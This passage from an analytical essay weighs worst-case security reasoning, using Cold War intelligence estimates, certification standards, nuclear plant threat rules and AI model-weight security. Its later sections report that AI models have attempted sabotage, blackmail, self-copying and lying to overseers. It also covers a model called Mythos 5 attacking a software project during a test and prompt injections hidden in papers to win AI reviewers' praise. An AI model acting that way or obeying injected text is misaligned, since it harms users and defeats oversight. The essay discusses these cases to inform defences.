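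This is a good reason to give ruin extra weight, but the probability still matters. If the yearly risk of bankruptcy were one in a billion, the company would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. Caution can also cause irreversible losses. When volcanic ash from Iceland threatened aircraft in 2010, flying risked a crash, but Schneier points out that grounding the planes could kill patients waiting for transplant organs.

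He also objects that worst-case thinkers want proof that the worst case is impossible. Nobody can prove that for a flight or a power station, and we don't usually ask for such proof when the risk is an accident; airline passengers, for example, accept a low rate of crashes.

A low failure rate is much less reassuring against an attacker, who searches for the rare cases that fail. It's then reasonable to want strong evidence that there is no weakness to find, as long as whoever asks for it specifies a class of adversary. A security engineer can try to show that nobody with less than $50 million can read a message, but has no way to start on a request to show that nothing terrible can happen.

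Schneier would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. For AI, this rule doesn't settle who has to prove what. A company that releases a more capable model is changing something, which seems to favour caution, but a government that bans the model is changing something too.

His next objection is that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of electricity and collapse into anarchy. Before the invasion of Iraq, people could fear either that Saddam Hussein might have nuclear weapons and would use them, or that an invasion would spread violence across the Middle East.

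People can avoid the contradiction by considering the worst outcome of every option. One way to do this, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin supports both building the power station and not building it only if their worst outcomes are equally bad.

Maximin's recommendation depends on how far each side traces the consequences. If the worst outcome of not building the power station is a series of blackouts, maximin rejects the station, but if it is anarchy, maximin may favour building. Specifying an adversary class helps, because every option is then judged against the same attackers. This works for choosing between two ciphers or two safeguards, but less well for deciding whether to halt AI development, where one side fears losing control of an AI and the other fears that a hostile government will build it first. Unless both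 sides agree on which outcomes to consider, maximin favours whichever side describes the worse one.

Schneier's last objection is that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because it directs attention to what people don't know and can only imagine. He quotes the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who said that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Schneier thinks people who reason like this fill a gap in their knowledge with imagination, then treat the gap as a reason to act. He calls this habit "possibilistic thinking".

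Sometimes, though, there is no data for calculating a probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of AI catastrophe. Leaving the danger out of the calculation would treat its probability as zero. A planner may not need an exact figure. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $50 billion loss, she only has to judge whether the chance of that loss is above one in 50,000.

This reply is strong for cheap precautions. For expensive ones, the break-even probability may fall in the range where informed people disagree, in which case not knowing the true probability matters a great deal. Treating the loss as infinite makes the break-even probability zero, which would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster, including precautions that contradict each other.

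### Claims that no evidence can refute

Unlike Schneier, whose objections concern decisions, Cormac Herley raises an objection about evidence. His *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the fact that people can observe insecurity but not security. If a thief empties an account, its password was not secure, but an account that nobody has emptied yet may still be emptied tomorrow. Herley has used a six-character lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, and he accepts that this doesn't show the password is secure.

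Let S be the set of secure systems and X the set of systems that have some protective measure. Two claims about the measure are easy to confuse:

- The measure is sufficient: every system in X is in S.
- The measure is necessary: every system in S is in X.

One successful attack on a system that has a security measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require a secure system without it, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. So if an expert wrongly says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure, no experience can prove her wrong.

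Herley concludes that defences only accumulate, because a new attack, or even speculation about one, is a reason to add a measure, while no observation is a reason to remove one. He cites a calculation about the advice to use a different password for every account. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, a user has to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and another log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits to match them to accounts, which is as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. A separate password is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from exposing an account at another, but treating it as necessary for every account makes the advice impossible to follow.

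A milder claim, such as "this measure improves security", can be just as hard to refute. Suppose that people who adopt the measure suffer as many thefts as people who don't. A defender of the measure can reply that attackers are using an easier method for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect a difference. The defender can also compare the measure to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Herley grants that all of these replies may be true, but someone could use them equally well to defend a useless measure.

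Cormac Herley's remedy is to state in advance when a security measure should make a visible difference. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he suggests describing the evidence that would change one's mind. The claim that "a sufficiently motivated attacker will get in" fails this test, because one can always say that the attackers so far weren't motivated enough.

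Claims about AI divide in the same way.

| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| No expert can jailbreak this model in less than a day | One expert who does | Yes |
| No model without measure X is safe | A model without X that will never do serious harm | No |
| Every model without X will do serious harm within two years | A model without X that does none in two years | Yes |
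| Measure X halves the success rate of attacks | Equal success rates with and without X | Yes, with enough attempts |

The AI Security Institute refuted several claims like the first one when it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Yudkowsky's view that safety should never rest on a limit to an AI's abilities is closer to the second claim. If developers safely relied on such limits for ten years, he could reply that the AI hadn't yet become capable enough to get past them. He might be right, but if he were wrong, no period of safe operation would show it.

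Herley's distinction also applies to the assumptions behind a threat model. If a designer underestimates what attackers can do, an attack will eventually expose her mistake, but nothing will expose it if she overestimates them. The omnipotence test consists entirely of assumptions about what an AI can do. But part of the argument for it is open to evidence. Yudkowsky's premise that nobody can confidently bound an AI's abilities would look weaker if developers published upper limits on the abilities of many new models in advance and the models stayed within them.

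Optimists can't observe security either, and even a mathematical proof covers only what its authors thought to include. Marcel Böhme's *Guarantees in Security* (2024) describes a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps information confidential. (This is a different Böhme from Moore's co-author.) The proof was 200,000 lines long, for a program of 8,700 lines. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. As with Arbital's password checker, the proof hadn't covered timing.

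Böhme recommends that researchers look for such counterexamples, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then look for the next one. Claims of sufficiency improve through this process, but people must survive each counterexample, so for the most dangerous AI systems they would have to find the flaws during testing.

The lifeboat comparison is the strongest reply to Herley, because a backup can be valuable even if nobody ever sees it work. But a shipowner can learn something about lifeboats without sinking the ship, by lowering them in harbour and counting how many people they hold. AI developers can similarly switch off a model's main safeguard in a test and see whether the backup stops the attackers. If the attackers do equally well with or without it, the developers have some reason to remove the backup. The test can't show that the backup is useless against everyone,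 but it provides the kind of feedback that Herley says is missing.

Herley concedes that leaving out any defence might be too risky when the target is very valuable. He also thinks unnecessary measures do less harm when they take effort only once, as a mathematical proof does, than when they take effort every day. Some unnecessary effort is probably justified when the target is an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

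Budgets are limited, so people have to rank security measures. Those who assume the worst often say they do so because they have no probabilities to use. Herley answers that they end up judging which assumptions are most plausible, which is also subjective. He cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

### Is it pointless to defend against the strongest attacker?

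Defenders who can't do everything might give up on the strongest attackers first. James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, makes this case in a humorous column, *This World of Ours* (2014). He writes that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Against everyone else, he says, it's probably enough to choose a good password and ignore emails from dubious pharmacies. He says nothing will help against the Mossad, which will use a drone to replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium if it wants your data. His mock defences include magical amulets and faking your own death to live in a submarine.

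This is sensible advice about priorities. Mickens complains that researchers study how to hijack pacemakers by radio when they could be making it easier to choose strong passwords, which would help far more people. The Mossad also has no interest in most people, and even formal security standards exclude some attackers. But the joke supports a general rule of not defending against the strongest attacker only if cost doesn't matter to that attacker and no attacker's abilities fall between those of the Mossad and a common thief.

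Cost limits how many people an agency can watch. When Schneier quoted the joke on his blog, in *Mickens on Security* (2015), a reader commented that the purpose of encryption is to make spying so expensive that agencies can only do it to selected targets. Suppose an agency has $1 billion a year. It can read the messages of a billion people at $1 each, but only 100,000 people if encryption forces it to break into each phone separately at $10,000 a phone. Encryption fails the worst-case test for each of the billion, because the agency could still choose any one of them, but it protects 99.99% of them in any given year.

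The gap between the Mossad and everyone else is also temporary. Another reader predicted that people from intelligence agencies would sell their techniques to criminals and private companies. That was speculation, but the history of DES supports the general point that strong attacks become cheap. By 1998, a civil liberties group could break DES, so anyone who had relied on it because they thought the NSA was not worth resisting would have been exposed to a much weaker attacker too.

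Even the strongest attackers have limits. The Mossad has to find another way around a good cipher with a 128-bit key, which is why it resorts to uranium in the joke. Other methods tend to cost more and carry a greater risk of exposure. Another of Schneier's commenters noted that Osama bin Laden survived for about ten years as the main target of the world's most advanced attacker.

Some AIs may be too dangerous for ordinary precautions but still unable to defeat every stronger precaution. Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during a test, seems to have been more than an ordinary engineering problem, but it was far from unstoppable. Adapting the joke to AI would leave out such cases, because it would imply that ordinary engineering will control a weak AI and nothing will control a superintelligent one, so there is no point in doing anything more.

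### Team B

American estimates of Soviet weapons during the Cold War are an example of how assuming the worst can go wrong. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, an essay for the CIA, the historian Raymond Garthoff says that analysts often leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought underestimating the Soviet Union might mean defeat, while overestimating it would bring only "over insurance". In December 1957 they estimated that it could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

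They later made the opposite mistake. In 1964 they assumed that the Soviet leaders wanted only enough such missiles to deter an attack, and predicted 400 to 700 by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. By the mid-1970s, members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates were still too complacent. In 1976 they persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let three panels of outsiders examine the same secret data.

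Two panels dealt with technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organisers deliberately chose members known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The panel had 12 weeks to decide whether the data could support a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested.

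Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that its leaders seemed to think they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Garthoff compares Team B's more specific judgments with later evidence.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
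| SS-16 mobile missiles | The programme would continue apace | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| Military spending | No sign that the civilian economy was holding it back | Leaders had just slowed it, and did not speed it up for nine years |
| Detecting submarines without using sound | The Soviet Union might already have a working system | The threat did not arise |

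Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its errors on important points always exaggerated the danger. He was writing for the agency that Team B had attacked, but the numbers of bombers and missiles don't depend on his opinion. It's harder to know what Soviet leaders wanted. Garthoff says there is no evidence that they ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war, but he accepts that the evidence can't fully settle the question.

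Official analysts overestimated Soviet forces too. From 1978 to 1985, even their lowest projections of Soviet warheads were too high. They also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the late 1970s, as Team B had, though Garthoff attributes the official analysts' error to missile tests that went better than expected.

Senators Malcolm Wallop and Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Wallop argued that the official estimates had been out of touch with the Soviet buildup for ten years, so it made sense to ask whether the data supported a more pessimistic view. Moynihan added that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who doubted the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This is a good argument for letting critics challenge an estimate, but a weaker defence of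 what Team B concluded. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends some of Team B's criticisms and maintains that American analysts continue to make several of the mistakes Team B identified.

The committee approved of outside review and found the two technical panels useful, but it thought the choice of members had predetermined the conclusions about Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He accepted that worst-case analysis has value, but thought the main estimate given to the president should also cover what was likely to happen.

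One can still defend Team B by arguing that too much insurance is better than too little when the danger is nuclear war. An underestimate could have been impossible to correct, while finding 235 bombers instead of the expected 500 might seem a welcome mistake. But the extra insurance may have been expensive. *Team B*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* subtitled "The trillion dollar experiment", examines whether the outside experts contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. Garthoff thinks the experts had little direct effect on the official estimates, so any wider influence probably came through politics and the press.

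Arming against a rival can also make the rival more dangerous. A government that sees another arming may arm in response, whereas buying fire insurance doesn't make a fire more likely. Garthoff says American analysts almost never considered that their own estimates, and the policies based on them, could affect the threat they were estimating. An AI developer who hurries because she assumes her rivals are about to overtake her could likewise make them more dangerous.

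In its argument about submarines, Team B treated a lack of evidence as evidence of danger. The official analysts had said that the Soviet Union was unlikely to learn to find American submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B reasonably replied that the analysts knew too little to be so confident. It then argued that the absence of a working system was hard to understand after so much Soviet spending, so the Soviet Union might already have one in secret.

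Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is wrong with this. Let D be the claim that a secret system exists and E the fact that American intelligence has seen none. Then

P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / [P(D) × P(E | D) + P(not D) × P(E | not D)]

Suppose the heavy spending makes it 20% likely that a secret system exists (D) before anyone looks. If no system exists, nobody will see one, so the probability of seeing nothing (E) is P(E | not D) = 1. If a system does exist and American intelligence would miss it half the time, the probability of D after seeing nothing is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If American intelligence would always miss it, the probability stays at 20%. The spending can be a reason to suspect a secret system, but seeing no system can't add to the suspicion.

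The same reasoning applies to an AI that behaves well in every test. If a misaligned AI would always pass, the results are no evidence either way. If a misaligned AI would sometimes fail, the results are some evidence that the AI is well-meaning. Anyone who finds a clean record suspicious needs a reason to think that a misaligned AI is more likely to pass than a well-meaning one, perhaps because it takes more care to avoid innocent mistakes.

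## How standards decide which attackers count

Team B and the official analysts disagreed about how strong an opponent to assume and had no agreed way to settle the question. People who write security standards have to settle it in advance by choosing an attacker somewhere between "anyone" and "the strongest imaginable", and their choice largely determines what meeting the standard means.

### Rating the attacker

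NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* gives organisations three scales for describing an attacker. Capability covers the attacker's skill, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what they want to do and how much they mind being noticed. Targeting is how specifically they have singled out the organisation. In shortened form, the scales are as follows.

| Rating | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
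|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (0) | Very limited | Disrupt or deface, without worrying about detection | Perhaps nobody in particular |
| Low (2) | Limited | Get sensitive information or cause disruption, without worrying about detection | A class of valuable organisations |
| Moderate (5) | Enough for several successful attacks | Gain a foothold and take or alter specific information, while trying to avoid detection | Particular organisations, using public information |
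| High (8) | Enough for several coordinated attacks | Undermine critical work, now or later, while taking great care to avoid detection | A particular organisation and its key people, using reconnaissance |
| Very high (10) | Enough for continuous, coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy the organisation's main work, hiding only as far as that helps | A particular organisation, down to specific employees and suppliers |

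Separate scales help because a capable attacker may not threaten every organization. In a village bakery's risk assessment, a spy agency would score 10 for capability but probably 0 for targeting.

On a scale of how serious attackers' intent is, vandals are at the bottom and don't mind being detected. Spies, near the top, mind a great deal, while saboteurs, at the very top, mind only if detection would spoil the attack. A defender who relies on the risk of exposure can therefore hope to deter spies, but has less hope of deterring vandals or saboteurs.

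NIST doesn't expect attackers to try something if they know it is beyond their abilities, if they don't think it would achieve their aims, or if they aren't targeting the organisation. The organisation then estimates how likely someone is to attempt an attack and how likely an attempt is to do harm. NIST doesn't specify how to combine the two estimates, and the choice of method can change the result completely.

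Suppose an attempt is unlikely (2 out of 10) but would probably do harm (8 out of 10). An organisation that takes the lower number gets 2, one that averages them equally gets 5, and one that takes the higher number gets 8. NIST also allows an organisation to count only the likelihood of harm, on the assumption that if an attack could do harm, somebody will try it. That is worst-case reasoning, and it gives 8 too. (If the ratings were probabilities of 20% and 80%, the chance of a harmful attack would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, which is lower than either.)

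NIST asks organisations to state which rule they used. A reader who sees only a final rating of "high" can't tell whether the organisation expects an attack or has assumed one. NIST also notes that organisations willing to accept more risk tend to want substantial evidence before they take a threat seriously, so two organisations with the same enemies may list different attackers.

### Scoring an attack

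The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Evaluators score each attack they find by how much it requires of an attacker, rather than rating the attacker. The total score is the attack potential needed to carry out the attack. Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which the testing laboratory atsec (2024) notes has the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022.

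One of the method's examples is a terminal that asks for a numerical code. Users choose codes of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. The evaluator assumes the user has picked only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can avoid the lock by making five guesses every five minutes. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

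The table below gives scores for this attack and a harder one, invented for comparison, in which an expert finds a payment card's secret key by measuring how much electricity its chip uses.

| Factor | Range of points | Guessing the code | Reading the card's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Within a week: 1 | Three weeks: 4 |
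| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Public: 0 | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (a month's access or 100 samples) | Unlimited: 0 | Less than a day and under ten cards: 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
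| Total | | 1 | 18 |

(The method's text describes access to the terminal as "easy", which would add a point under its own table. The terminal fails either way.)

The evaluator then looks up the total for the easiest attack that worked.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
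| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

The terminal can't qualify for any level, and the card can qualify for level 3. If the attack on the card needed custom equipment, which scores 7 instead of 4, the total would be 21 and the card could qualify for level 4.

A certificate at level 5 therefore means that every successful attack the evaluators found needs at least 25 points, so the product may still have known weaknesses. Below 25 points, the evaluators reason from the worst case, since they may try any method and a single successful attack is enough to fail the product. This is the same as the earlier budget test, but measured in points instead of dollars.

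The points table doesn't include the attacker's motivation. In principle, motivation is part of attack potential under this method, because a highly motivated attacker will acquire more skill and equipment. But it's hard to turn motivation into a probability of attack, so whoever writes the security requirements has to consider it when choosing a level. A maker of bank cards might pick level 5 because thieves have a lot to gain.

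The scoring also gives points for secrecy, which cryptographers have avoided relying on since Kerckhoffs. If the attack on the card needed information that only a few of the maker's employees have, its score for knowledge would rise from 3 to 11. The total would be 26, and the card could qualify for level 5 with no change to the chip. If that information leaked online, the total would fall to 15. The score fairly describes what the attack requires today, but a buyer who plans to use the card for ten years should want to know how many points depend on a secret.

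A published attack tool can lower the score further. Suppose somebody releases a program that lets a layman read the card's key in an afternoon with the same specialised equipment. The attack then scores 0 for time, expertise and knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment, so the card no longer qualifies for any level.

The point values "are not mathematically proven", according to the method itself, and evaluators may adjust them for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own guidance for some hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Evaluators also have to check for weaknesses that are rated hard to exploit separately but are easy to exploit together.

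### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that American nuclear power plants have to defend against. This description, called the "design basis threat", covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. Plant owners employ private guards to stop them. The public version describes several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider. The NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping terrorists.

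The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC chose this attacker. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed and someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks, it added more attackers, more weapons and a bigger bomb.

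The design basis threat has never been the strongest attack anyone could mount. Under a 1967 rule, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, owners don't have to protect a plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. A newer part of the NRC's rules has the same exclusion, according to CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a copy of federal regulations as of May 2026.

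This exclusion is based on who is responsible for stopping an attack rather than how likely the attack is. A foreign air force could destroy a power plant, but the plant's guards aren't supposed to fight it, because that is the government's job. The approach works as long as the government can do that job and everyone agrees on who counts as an enemy. Al Qaeda was plainly hostile to the United States, but the NRC did not use the rule to excuse plants from defending against it. It said instead that private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop some threats, such as an attack from the air.

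The dispute over the 2003 revision was largely about the word "reasonably". The NRC's threat analysts had little evidence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they studied terrorist attacks worldwide. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells and rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to get caught while preparing. They also assumed that several cells wouldn't attack one plant together, although several cells may have worked together on September 11.

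In January 2003 they sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the assumption that a violent insider might take part. It estimated that defending against one weapon would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year. For all 65 sites, the initial cost would be $65 million to $455 million. The institute also argued that some of these weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, so stopping them was the government's responsibility.

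The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and removed some of the weapons, but they kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The NRC's commissioners, who had the final vote, removed that weapon and one other. They also let plants that screened and monitored their staff treat a violent insider as less likely.

GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined", but criticised two parts of it. The analysts who assessed the threat also collected the industry's objections, which made it look as if industry had influenced their view of what terrorists could do. The commissioners had no explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably be expected to stop, and they had removed two weapons despite strong intelligence for including them. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the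 other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

The NRC replied that the analysts had changed the draft because of further analysis, not the industry's objections, and that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. Some of the analysts' reasons were plausible, since terrorists had rarely used bombs as big as the one in the draft. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than GAO, saying in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that GAO's report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO had shown that the industry had an opportunity for influence and that several changes matched what it wanted, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the industry caused them.

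A comparison with the Department of Energy strengthens the criticism. The department has its own design basis threat for sites where terrorists might try to release radioactive material. Its officials used similar intelligence but included weapons that the NRC had left out, so the two agencies required guards to prepare for different attackers.

Cost is a legitimate reason to leave an attacker out. The nuclear industry said it had already spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, and money spent on guards can't be spent on anything else. But the cost of stopping a weapon isn't evidence about whether terrorists have it. If the same people judge both the threat and the cost, readers can't tell whether a weapon was left out of the standard because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because it would be expensive to stop. GAO recommended that the NRC separate the two tasks and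 write down its criteria. GAO later reported that the NRC had moved the job of collecting feedback away from its threat analysts.

The choice of attacker also limited what the NRC could learn from its tests. Its inspectors stage mock attacks in which a professional team tries to reach vital equipment using only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Passing doesn't show that a plant could stop a larger or better-armed team. The NRC later approved an optional, harder exercise for plants that clearly won their first two. By November 2005, it had tested 20 of the 65 sites under the new rules. GAO's staff watched a test at one plant whose ability to defend itself was "at best questionable".

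Meanwhile, Congress had passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors in a new revision, including attackers with expert knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The proposed rule covered several teams attacking from different directions, attackers willing to die, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Some of this was already in the secret 2003 version. The final rule came out in March 2007. Within two months, the advocacy group Public Citizen and a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked a federal appeals court to review it (Public Citizen, *Petition for Review*, 2007).

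### Who might steal an AI model

AI developers face a similar choice when they protect a model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can strip out the safeguards and run the model anywhere. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND sort possible thieves into five categories by the size of the operation they could mount. Each category has a matching security level, which a developer reaches if its defences would probably stop an operation of that size.

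| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people with varied skills for a year | Up to $10 million |
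| 5 | The most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

These levels are budget tests that state the budget, which makes them much clearer than a promise of "strong security". But the budget is only part of each description. It covers a single operation and leaves out the equipment, stolen passwords and access to communications networks that a state agency may have built up over decades. A criminal group with $10 million therefore couldn't simply buy what an agency can do with the same sum.

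RAND's categories also separate two attackers that people often group together as "a state". The same agency might spend $10 million on a model that mildly interests it and $1 billion on one it considers vital. As a developer's model becomes more valuable, its security level can therefore become inadequate even if no new attacker appears.

Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach when they wrote, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The 1967 nuclear rule handles the same problem by making the government responsible for defending against foreign enemies. No such rule assigns the job of stopping a foreign agency from stealing a company's model, so if a developer excludes that agency from the attackers it plans for, there may be nobody else responsible.

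The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal that names the attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of the model's current and likely future capabilities.

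The code doesn't set a budget for any of these attackers, and it names states only indirectly, as one kind of attacker a developer might expect. A developer could satisfy the wording while planning for a fairly weak attacker. The requirement is still useful because outsiders can criticise a stated goal, as GAO wanted to be able to do with the NRC's criteria.

Some developers' safety policies list the attackers that their security standards don't cover. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a security standard for models that could give significant help to people making chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

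Anthropic left out the states and the groups with similar resources because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm, which further testing was supposed to confirm. This doesn't rule them out as attackers. A state with its own weapons laboratories may learn little about weapons from the model, but it could want the weights for other reasons, such as catching up in AI. It could also leak them to people whom the model would help a great deal.

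The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, level 2 should stop a lone professional with $10,000 to spend, but a developer at that level does not claim to stop a cybercrime syndicate with $1 million.

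Both companies revise these policies often, so an exclusion from 2025 may not hold today. Readers of a newer version can check which attacker is the strongest it covers, why it excludes stronger ones, and whether anyone else has agreed to deal with the attackers it leaves out.

### Treating the model as one of the attackers

All these lists were written mainly with human attackers in mind, though the EU code also asks developers to guard against insider threats that include a model copying out its own weights or sabotaging their work. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (June 2026) make a similar proposal for AI that the US government uses, in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They wrote this memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network.

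The argument starts from the US government's definition of an insider threat as someone who has authorised access to information, networks or other resources and uses it in a way that harms national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". AI models now have such access. They run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users.

Researchers have seen models attempt harmful acts such as sabotage, blackmail, unauthorised disclosure and copying themselves elsewhere. Models have also lied to their overseers and secretly used tools they weren't supposed to have. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that most of these observations come from artificial tests, which don't show that a model would do the same in real use. They still think the behaviour is a good enough reason to prepare.

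The word "unwittingly" means that a model that leaks a secret by mistake would qualify as an insider threat, as a scheming model would. So an agency could add models to its list of attackers without first deciding whether any of them has hostile aims. This approach would have helped with Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project while apparently trying to complete its assigned task.

Pistillo and colleagues found that most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes that screen and monitor staff may not cover AI. They recommend three measures:

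- testing each model under hostile conditions that resemble its actual job
- monitoring it continuously, so as to report and block harmful actions
- adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and the monitoring

The definitions do have a gap, and it is fairly easy to fix. Their suggestion that AI models may now be a greater risk than human staff has less support, because it rests on the lack of a programme for AI and they don't estimate how often either kind of insider causes harm. They also call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". That is true of the damage a leak would do, but research on AI control shows that some of the defences available differ.

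In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) considers AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. He recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" when working out what could go wrong. Like Pistillo and colleagues' third measure, this advice is meant to work even if the model behaves badly.

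His reason is that an agent can do harm if the company supplying the model is dishonest, if the model makes a mistake or misunderstands an instruction, or if an outsider tricks it, and nobody knows how to rule out any of these completely. A defence that would hold against a malicious model would hold in all three cases, so the defender doesn't need to know which is most likely. This reasoning doesn't assume that models are likely to be malicious.

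Outsiders can trick a model because it receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. In 2025 a researcher found such hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers, including one for any AI reviewer to give only a positive review.

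Rescorla's defence relies on the separation between an agent's model and the ordinary program around it. To send an email, for example, the model can only write a request, which the program reads and carries out. The damage a malicious model can do therefore depends mainly on which requests the program will carry out.

Suppose an AI assistant can only check when people are free and create meetings. If the model is malicious, it can fill everyone's calendar with fake meetings and perhaps reveal who is busy, but it can't empty a bank account. If the user also lets it read and send email, it can forward private messages to a stranger. Each new permission makes the assistant more useful but also increases the worst damage it could do, so the user has to decide whether the added help justifies the risk.

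This is worst-case reasoning about the model's intentions but not its powers. Unlike Yudkowsky in the omnipotence test, Rescorla is willing to rely on a barrier. That works for a calendar assistant because the list of permitted actions is short enough to check.

The barrier is harder to judge when a tool is powerful. Some programming assistants can run any command on the user's computer, and Rescorla says it can be very difficult to reason about how safe a given tool is. A more capable model may also find uses that the tool's designers never considered, so limits that contain current models may not contain it.

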